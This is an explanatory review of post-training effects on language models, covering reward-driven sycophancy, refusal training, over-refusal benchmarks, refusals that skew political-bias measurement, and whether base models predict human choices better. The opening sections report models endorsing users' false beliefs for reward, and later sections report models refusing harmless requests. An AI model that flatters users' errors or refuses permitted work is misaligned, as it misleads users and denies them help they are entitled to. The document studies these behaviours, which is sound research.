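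Suppose a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and answers that endorse it receive 0.2 more reward than answers that correct it. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e², or about 7.4, so the model endorses the belief about 65% of the time. If the model had started at 0.1%, the same training would raise the rate to only 0.7%. Sycophancy therefore increases most where the model was initially unsure.

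Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 answers to each prompt that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned model and kept only the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training raised the overall rate of sycophancy in the one comparison they made between an RLHF model and its SFT version.

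The researchers think the bias starts with the raters, who may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They also think their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges.

Evidence from open models casts some doubt on that remedy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much models' agreement rose when users stated a view, and found that post-training increased this effect in all four model families whose training stages it compared. The effect grew most sharply during the DPO stage of Olmo 3.1 32B, from 19 to 42 points. The developers of the Olmo 3 models built their preference data mostly without human raters, so models can evidently pick up a tendency to agree in other ways, perhaps from AI judges and answer-writing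 models that learned it from people. The study also found that post-training does not inevitably produce every kind of sycophancy, since recent frontier models resist the tag question "right?", which none of the open models resisted at any stage.

### One careful answer or a divided public

There is a good case for an assistant whose opinions vary less than the public's. A model that matched a divided public would, by chance, argue for a lower voting age to some users and against it to others. Most users would be better served by one consistent answer that sets out both sides. Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching public opinion exactly may be undesirable, and they offer their questions as a way to examine models rather than as a training target.

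That case supports caution, however, and some of the measured changes made models less cautious. A model that assigns a probability above 99% to approving of a president is consistent but hardly cautious, and preference training on UltraFeedback made neutral answers less common. The case doesn't support sycophancy either, because a sycophantic model's answers vary with what each user has just said rather than with the arguments or public opinion.

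The argument for consistency also fails when a model's answers are meant to stand in for people's. A campaign testing a message on simulated voters would want to see how many object and which groups they belong to. In the post-trained models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested, members of each group were too alike, and the groups were about twice as far apart as real ones. A base model is better for this purpose, though still imperfect.

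An assistant that always gives the same even-handed answer can still report that public opinion is split, say, 60 to 40. Post-trained models were generally better at estimating such figures, but even the best of them was off by 14 points on average. Users who ask only what the model thinks may also never learn that the public is divided.

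## How post-training produces refusals

Post-trained models sometimes refuse requests for things like help with a burglary or an opinion on a tax. Developers intend most of these refusals, unlike models' tendency to repeat the same few jokes. Base models also refuse some requests, so refusal does not originate entirely in post-training.

### What a base model does with a harmful request

A base model continues a harmful request in whatever way the context makes likely. After a question about breaking into a house, the next text might be an answer, more questions like it, or a reply telling the writer to call a locksmith. People wrote many refusals before chatbots existed, so a base model has also learned to produce them.

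In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B), usually formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for their post-trained versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

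Qwen and Gemma may have learned some of these refusals from other chatbots, because their training text was collected after ChatGPT's release. Readers of the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, its post-trained version, were long and moralising.

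The refusal rate also depends heavily on the context. Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data, refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The 48% figure therefore applies to three models under particular prompts, and Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact number.

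Developers can also teach safer behaviour during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models on prompts designed to draw out harmful text. An ordinary base model produced such text in 9.9% of cases, while two pretrained with regular reflections on safety did so in 2.9% and 1.0%. Conversely, a post-trained model may refuse very little. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. Post-training makes refusal common only when developers include examples of it or reward it.

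### Teaching a model to refuse

The simplest way to teach refusal is by imitation. Developers add harmful requests to the SFT data and pair each with a refusal. A model's replies after SFT tend to be about as varied as the examples it was trained on, so similar refusals tend to produce a stock reply.

Preference training can teach a model to weigh one answer against another. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of the HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, people asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, people tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two, and training then favoured the other one.

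These comparisons conflict because a refusal is often the less helpful answer but the more harmless one. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did worse than chance at predicting the other. A reward model trained on both could learn to favour helping with ordinary requests and refusing harmful ones, but it had to tell the two apart.

Because preference training amplifies small differences in reward, even a slight scoring error can cause many needless refusals. Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses a harmless but alarming-sounding request 3% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores a refusal 0.3 higher than an answer. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of refusal by e³, or about 20, so the model refuses 38% of the time.

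Developers can write rules that separate help from harm and have a model apply them, instead of leaving that judgment to raters. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Each safety topic has a written policy that defines safe and unsafe answers. In the SFT stage, a reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model checks the answers against the policy and discards unsafe ones. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules.

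In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for compliance with the safety policy and the other for helpfulness. The final reward is the product of the two scores. A detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for compliance gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for compliance gets 0.1, while a general explanation that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for a serious violation, but a compliant answer that offers some help gets a higher reward than a bare refusal.

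In this system, policy writers rather than raters decide what counts as safe, but their written rules still need interpretation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) notes that such methods leave language models to decide whether and how to comply with a request, and that researchers have raised doubts about the reliability of model judges. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that the restrictions RLHF imposes are difficult to scrutinise because training embeds them so deeply in the model.

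### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A model that learns to refuse requests based on their surface features will also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. A typical test question is how to "kill" a computer process. *Beyond Safe Data* gives two stranger examples from SafeLM, a model trained for safety from pretraining onwards. It refused to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling the style inappropriate, and to design a nappy advertisement, because it would not help with anything about children's products.

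XSTest, a test from 2023, contains safe prompts that share words or topics with dangerous ones. It also includes unsafe prompts, without which a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that seem harmful, and its "Hard" subset contains prompts that even strong models tended to refuse. FalseReject, from 2025, has a similar purpose.

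Current models do very well on XSTest and much worse on newer tests. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran these tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject's. XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between leading models, so a low refusal rate on it does not mean that over-refusal has disappeared. Neither range estimates how often ordinary users are refused, because the tests consist of deliberately awkward cases. Some of the FalseReject refusals may also reflect disagreement over which requests are harmless.

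Separate classifiers, programs that screen conversations, can also block requests. Jordan found that on OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused 6.2%. OpenAI also combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers. Users may not be able to tell the two apart, but only trained refusals are evidence about what post-training does to a model.

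This may partly explain why Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, though Anthropic also used different prompts. According to the same report, the model still responded harmlessly to most harmful requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Better judgement can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once.

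The tension persists. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

Refusal training treats each request as either safe or unsafe, which requires the model to infer the user's intent. This works poorly for "dual-use" requests, such as questions about biology or computer security, where the same information could help a student or an attacker. OpenAI's safe completions focus on the content of the answer instead of the user's intent. The model can answer in full, give general information without operational detail, or decline with a reason and suggest something else. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, which now depends on whether an answer would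 make harm materially easier. The model should still refuse if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and another model graded the answers. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Its safe answers were also more helpful. The gain was small on benign and dual-use requests but more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious requests.

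Part of that large gain comes from the scale, which by definition gave a flat refusal the lowest mark and safety advice or useful alternatives higher ones. Outside reviewers' judgements are better evidence. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

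OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from safe completions.

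Other developers' models now do something similar. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models from six developers and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. On average, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% provided substantive alternative information. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises several user studies in which people generally preferred refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare ones.

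Anthropic has also reduced outright refusals without changing how a model words its answer. Its Claude Fable 5 system passes some flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. According to early figures in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

### When a model declines to give an opinion

Refusals also complicate attempts to measure a model's political views. A model may refuse to say how it would vote because its developer wants it to stay neutral on contested questions. If researchers discard the refusals, their results describe only the model's views on the questions it answered or, in studies of several models, only the views of the models that answered.

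In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 72 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler excluded four models because they refused more than a quarter of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. The main finding, that the models cluster left of the centre of the Swiss parliament, therefore doesn't cover the models that refused most often.

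Barmettler also asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums in each of the country's four national languages. Mistral's model refused 42% of the questions in Romansh, the smallest of these languages, and voted "yes" on 82% of those it answered. Counting each refusal as a "no" would lower the "yes" share to about 48%, but neither figure is quite right, because a refusal is not a vote against. The same model voted "yes" only 17% of the time in German, so the language clearly mattered, but the size of the gap depends on how one treats refusals.

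The distortion is worse when a model refuses one side more than the other. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The models refused only 790 of about 74,000 requests, but they refused to write opposing passages 2.86 times as often as supporting ones. On climate change, an opposing passage was one that argued against environmental policies. GPT-5.4-mini alone refused 256 requests for opposing passages and 107 for supporting ones.

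An analysis of only the finished passages would miss this difference. But the difference did not change this study's main result, that the language of the prompt affected a model's neutral passages more than the choice of model did. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation with the refusals included, and 69.5% when Amayuelas and colleagues dropped the affected combinations of model, language and topic.

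A model's overall refusal rate does not show whether it treats both sides of a political dispute alike. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of the prompts outright but refused just one prompt of a pair in only 3.8% of pairs. Qwen3.5-397B refused fewer prompts, 10.6%, but was less even-handed, refusing just one prompt in 12.2% of pairs. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 US presidential election, Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict public opinion of Kamala Harris, on the grounds that it avoided partisan predictions, but predicted public opinion of Donald Trump.

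Simply adding the refusals back into the analysis can make the problem worse. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, for example whether the model would rent such a person a room. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 43 of 60 such questions when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. The other two models refused none.

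The researchers then scored all the replies with seven common tools for detecting bias. None detected the unequal refusals, because a polite "I can't help with that" contains no insult or stereotype. On one measure, the answers about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high for bias as those about Americans, and including the refusals lowered this ratio to 1.95. The group that the model refused more often therefore appeared to be treated more fairly. The study covers only small models, and only one of them refused, but the same problem would affect any tool that scores one reply at a time.

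Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome for each group, alongside the content of the answers. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Swedish election issues, treats refusals as a separate outcome, with their own category next to five degrees of support and opposition. Refusals made up 0.9% of its 146,350 outputs. When refusals are this rare, leaving them out may matter little. Santurkar and colleagues left the refusal option out of their main comparison with the US public because it has no place on an ordered scale, and the models they tested seldom chose it.

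### Would people refuse the same requests?

People usually soften refusals with an apology, a hedge or an excuse. When Li, Wang and colleagues compared the refusals of 16 models with research on how people refuse, they found little of this. Ninety per cent of the models' refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% gave an explanation before the refusal itself. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of cases and cited their own rules in 6%.

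This style is recent in some respects. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 4% or fewer. Models also differ in how they explain refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%.

The comparison with people is indirect because the researchers did not ask anyone to respond to the same 200 requests. Much of the research on human refusals is about invitations and everyday favours, and a person asked to help plan a violent crime might well be blunt. Bluntness is harder to defend when users are vulnerable. About 40% of refusals to requests about suicide or self-harm described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

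There is less evidence on whether people would refuse the same requests. In OpenAI's study, reviewers compared two answers and chose the one that better balanced helping with avoiding harm. They favoured the models trained on safe completions, which suggests that refusal-trained models had been more restrictive, or at least less useful, than people wanted. But the reviewers did not say which requests a model should refuse outright.

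People's judgements are also an unsteady standard, since the same raters in PluriHarms reversed some of theirs when requests were reworded. But people can consider circumstances that models may ignore. Li, Wang and colleagues cite work by Pattison and colleagues (2026) on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help someone evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions on content, found that models largely refused to satirise or justify violence whether local speech rules were permissive or restrictive.

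Refusal training therefore narrows a model by design. It makes one kind of reply to a harmful request far more common, and it limits how far users can steer the model, since a safeguard would be useless if any user could switch it off by asking. For a request that almost everyone considers dangerous, a model that always refuses is less varied than the base model but closer to what most people would want. Where people disagree, as they do about satire or unjust laws, a uniform refusal replaces their range of judgements with the developer's policy, and the model may behave more like a cautious employee following company rules than like the public.

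## Whether post-trained models predict human behaviour better or worse

Behavioural fit is how much probability a model assigns to what a person actually did, whereas refusals and stated opinions are the model's own replies to a user. It matters to anyone who hopes to test an experiment, a policy or a teaching plan on simulated people before involving real ones.

Two large comparisons from 2026 found that base models usually predict people better than their post-trained versions. Most exceptions occurred when a model got a single question and no record of the person's earlier choices.

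### Twenty-six million responses

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. The tasks include memory tests, gambles, moral dilemmas and economic games.

Each item is a written transcript of one participant's session, with the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one session, a participant judges whether compound words exist in English, pressing E if they do and R if they don't. The participant presses R for "descentmajor" and "bunkpunk", and also for "seaplane", which is a real word. To test a model, the researchers give it the transcript up to each response and record the probability it assigns to the key the person pressed. They then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities,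 so a lower average means better predictions.

A model that gives R only a 1% chance after "seaplane", because the word exists, gets a penalty of 4.6. A model that gives R a 20% chance, to allow for human error, gets a penalty of 1.6. To score well, a model therefore has to predict when people make mistakes as well as identify the right answers.

Base models predicted human behaviour better than post-trained models in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Binz and colleagues measure the loss from post-training with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. The average loss was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

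These losses are consistent but small. By convention, even a d of 0.2 counts as a small effect. If the penalties followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random penalty from a post-trained model was higher than a random penalty from its base model about 53% of the time.

The losses are not specific to RLHF either. The instruction-tuned models had received several kinds of training, including SFT and preference training, and the study does not separate their effects. Models trained on images also fitted human behaviour less well. Raters' preferences do not obviously explain this, although such models have often had instruction training too.

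The gap is larger in newer models, at least in the Qwen family. For instruction-tuned versions, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, and the post-trained models did not keep pace. Binz and colleagues attribute this to changes in post-training, but results from one family can't show which changes are responsible or whether other families follow the same trend.

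Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell after post-training in experiments with a fixed set of choices. Overconfidence cannot explain this drop, because where people split 60/40, a model that predicts 95/5 is right 60% of the time, just like one that predicts 60/40. Post-training must therefore also have changed which choice gets the highest probability. Overconfidence may still explain part of the loss, because it raises the penalty, but the accuracy results do not show how much comes from overconfidence and how much from the change in the top choice.

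The format of the transcripts doesn't explain the result either. Post-trained models normally see special markers around a user's message, but they did even worse with these markers, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

Every type of experiment showed some loss, with the largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, which includes tasks like the word test. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites the shortcuts people take. The first idea has some independent support from a study they cite, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2024), which found that base models predicted people's reading times better than instruction-tuned models did. The domain averages fit both ideas but don't test them.

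### Telling the model who the participant is

Researchers who simulate people often begin the prompt with a persona, a short description of the person to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested whether such details help a model predict a particular participant's behaviour. They used Psych-201, which records many participants' age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, and put these details before each transcript as a short interview.

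The details made almost no difference in either base or instruction-tuned models. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) in one small Llama model to d = 0.02 (slightly better) in a large one. The result was the same in developmental experiments alone, where age is known to affect behaviour.

One likely reason is that the transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses. Fifty previous choices are probably more useful for predicting the next one than the participant's age. The result also applies only to individuals. A persona can still bring a model's answers closer to a group's, as several earlier studies reported, without improving its prediction for any one member.

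### Bargaining, persuasion and other games

Another test used games in which people respond to an opponent over several rounds. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions. (They are a different group from the Shapira and colleagues who studied sycophancy.)

In their bargaining game, two players divide a sum of money. One proposes a split, sometimes with a message, and the other accepts or rejects it. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one, but the money may have lost up to 20% of its value by then. If the players don't agree in time, both get nothing. One player was a person and the other a language model, and the person was not told this. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer better than what waiting could bring, but a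 person who has just received two insulting offers may reject a decent third one.

To obtain a prediction, the researchers gave a model the rules, the dialogue so far and the start of a data record that stopped just before the decision. As in the multiple-choice surveys, they rescaled the next-token probabilities of the possible answers, here "accept" and "reject". They then correlated the predicted chance of acceptance with what people did. Correlation is unaffected by a constant error, such as rating every offer 10 points too acceptable, and penalises overconfidence less than the log-likelihood does.

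The other games were a price negotiation, a persuasion game in which a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's description of a product, and two classic games played ten times in a row. One of the two classic games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, and the post-trained model had it in the other 22. The table shows how often each kind of model was ahead. The number of usable pairs varies between columns.

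| Game | All rounds: base – post-trained | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 – 4 | 32 – 61 | 82 – 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 – 4 | 23 – 30 | 31 – 8 |
| Negotiation | 25 – 1 | 33 – 39 | 56 – 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 – 13 | – | – |

The correlations of base and post-trained models with human decisions often differed widely. In bargaining, the median gap was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation was 0.39 before post-training and −0.27 after, so the post-trained model tended to predict acceptance when people refused. The base models were also inaccurate, with no correlation above about 0.45 in this game.

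The ratio of 9.7 to 1 depends partly on which comparisons count. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these filters, base models were ahead in 380 comparisons and post-trained models in 100, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. The pairs are also not independent, because many come from the same developer and some share a post-trained model. The study's p-value (below 10⁻⁴⁰) therefore exaggerates the certainty. But base models were ahead in each of the seven largest model families, and they stayed ahead in the combined results under every choice of filter the researchers tried.

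In the main comparison, base models received plain text and post-trained models received the markers they normally see. To check whether this mattered, the researchers also tested both models with the same format. The base models led by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the markers, which the base models had never been trained on. The difference in format may therefore account for part of the original lead, but the base models keep a clear lead without it.

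Changing the instructions made little difference to the results. The researchers told models to predict what a participant had decided, to observe from outside, or to play as someone selfish, emotional or fair-minded. Across the ten versions of the instructions that produced enough data, base models predicted better than post-trained models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. When told to predict a human participant, they did better in 105 of 108. The post-trained models' errors therefore can't come simply from giving their own answers instead of predicting someone else's.

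### What people endorse and what people do

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a "normative bias". They argue that raters reward fair, cooperative and socially appropriate answers, so a post-trained model learns to predict the behaviour that people endorse. Real players also bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. If they are right about the bias, post-trained models should predict people well when people behave as they are supposed to. Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction in two settings without repeated play.

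The first setting was 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two options. Post-trained models predicted people's choices better in 57 of 71 pairs, or 4.1 to 1. The second was 1,001 choices between two lotteries, for example a 60% chance of $10 and otherwise $2, against an 80% chance of $7 and otherwise $1. Post-trained models predicted these choices better in 62 of 90 pairs, or 2.2 to 1. They also predicted choices better in the first round of the longer games, before either player had any history to react to.

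This reversal makes it unlikely that post-training just damaged the models in general, because they would then have done worse everywhere. The evidence for a normative bias in particular is weaker.

The first-round lead is statistically significant only in bargaining. In persuasion and negotiation, it could easily be chance. The results for the one-shot games have a more serious inconsistency. In the study's appendix, every model's correlation with human choices in these games is between about −0.13 and 0.16. None reaches the filter's threshold of 0.3, so no pair should have passed, yet the study reports that 71 did. Either the listed correlations or the description of the analysis must be wrong, and the ratio of 4.1 to 1 is provisional until the researchers resolve this.

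The result for lotteries depends on the model family. Post-training raised the correlation of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.19 to 0.67. But in the Qwen family, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of 32 pairs, including all five pairs with at least 32 billion parameters. If post-training generally produced a bias, it should also appear in Qwen, the family with the most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium, at 0.41 on average compared with 0.28 for base models. However, people's choices also correlated with the equilibrium, at 0.62, so any model that predicts people better in these games will tend to be closer to it, whatever the reason for its success. A better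 test would use only games in which people depart from the equilibrium.

"Normative" also has two meanings here that can conflict. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, while the socially approved choice is to cooperate. A model that had learned what raters endorse should lean towards cooperation and away from the equilibrium, yet the study treats closeness to the equilibrium as a sign of the same bias. It is also unclear whether human raters taught the models anything about such behaviour, because the 120 pairs include the Olmo 3 models, whose preference data came largely from other models.

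A simpler explanation fits much of the same evidence. Pretraining teaches a model to continue documents, and a record of someone's choices is a document with a pattern to continue. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions. Base models should therefore do better when they are given a history of choices, and post-trained models should do better when they are given only a question. This would explain the change after the first round, and why Binz and colleagues found losses in every domain, including risky choices, while many post-trained models gained on lotteries. Most transcripts in Psych-201 contain a participant's earlier responses, whereas Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery alone.

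Ignoring the history can't be the whole explanation. A model that ignored it should have a correlation near zero in later rounds, but several large post-trained models had clearly negative correlations in bargaining. Their predictions of which offers people accept must have been systematically wrong. A normative bias could cause such errors, and Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which language models assumed that people are more rational than they are. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving base and post-trained models the same lottery problems with and without the participant's earlier answers.

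### Biases that appear, fade and reverse

Psychologists have documented many ways in which human judgement departs from logic and statistics. In anchoring, people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. In framing, people choose differently depending on whether a doctor describes an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. Post-training sometimes weakens such biases in language models, as we would expect if it teaches models to give correct answers rather than human ones, but it can also introduce biases of this kind.

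Shapira and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that seem to conflict. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases that were absent in base models. Tjuatja and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF failed to mirror human response biases, which are shifts in people's survey answers caused by a question's wording or layout. Both findings can be true, because a model may acquire a bias without showing it in the same situations as people, or to the same degree.

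*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) later scored models on different biases and examined which models had similar scores across them. Pretraining was the main cause of the pattern, and random variation in training had a small effect. A bias that first becomes visible after instruction tuning may therefore come from the pretraining text.

Other evidence suggests that human-like errors have faded in newer models. Binz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, in which human-like intuitive errors emerged in earlier language models, then disappeared in ChatGPT. But in *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) still found biases when they gave 45 models multiple-choice versions of 220 decision scenarios. They collected more than 2.8 million answers, which fitted one of eight known biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. These rates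 alone don't show whether the models err as often as people do, or on the same questions.

Some recent models show biases in the opposite direction from people's. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured the direction of six biases in seven models. Anchoring ran in the human direction, but four of the other five biases were reversed in every model. A model with a reversed framing effect is worse for predicting people than a model with none. A researcher who checks only whether a model "resists" framing could miss the reversal and conclude that the model is neutral.

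Results are mixed even for anchoring, the most persistent of these biases. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices and told the sellers to use anchoring. The tactic worked on models as it does on people, though less well on reasoning models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues also found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor.

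Few of these studies compare a base model with its own post-trained version, so most can't show which stage of training changed a bias. They do show that counting a model's biases is a poor way to measure how well it predicts human behaviour, because a model can have as many biases as people do but different ones.

### Training a model on human choices

Developers usually design post-training to produce helpful, safe or correct answers. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, Centaur, to predict human behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

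Training used ordinary next-token prediction, as in SFT, but calculated the loss only on the participants' responses, not on the experimenters' instructions. RLHF, by contrast, trains the language model to write the answers that people choose rather than to predict their choices.

On participants whose data was held out of training, the average penalty fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which means the probability the model typically gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 56% to 64%. This gain had a Cohen's d of only 0.20. The losses from instruction tuning and reasoning training, 0.11 and 0.14, are each more than half as large as the gain from training on ten million human choices. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different datasets and were averaged differently, but it suggests that an effect below the conventional threshold for "small" can still matter.

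Centaur also predicted behaviour better than Llama when the task changed. One test replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third option to a gambling task, and a third used logical reasoning problems, which Psych-101 does not include. Centaur's penalty was lower than Llama's in all three, at 0.51 versus 0.63, 0.42 versus 0.62 and 1.65 versus 1.92.

Much of this success depends on the participant's earlier choices. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) reports a test of this on two experiments, one about gambles and one about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. With the full transcript, the model's fit exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, the best fit that the standard calculation allows, because it picked up patterns in each participant's record. When it had to predict each response separately, its fit fell to roughly half of that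 ceiling, about level with specialised psychological models. The record evidently helps a great deal when a model can use it, which supports the idea that base models do better in long games because they make better use of the history.

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person over a whole task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a task in which one of two options is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap without warning after 50 trials. A trivial model that expects people to repeat their last choice will be right on most trials. But when it makes its own choices, it will keep picking the same option long after the odds have changed.

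Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted the choices in this task better than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's ordinary post-trained model. But when each model played alone, with its own choices fed back to it, Llama's response to the swap was closer to the expected behaviour, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. The expected behaviour came from a simple learning formula, not real participants, but Centaur also diverged from human data in two other tasks.

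One of those was the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce this pattern, whereas Binz and colleagues (2025) report that Centaur's simulated runs scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. The two groups looked at different statistics, and a model can match people on one but not another. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. This objection counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but not as a predictor of behaviour.

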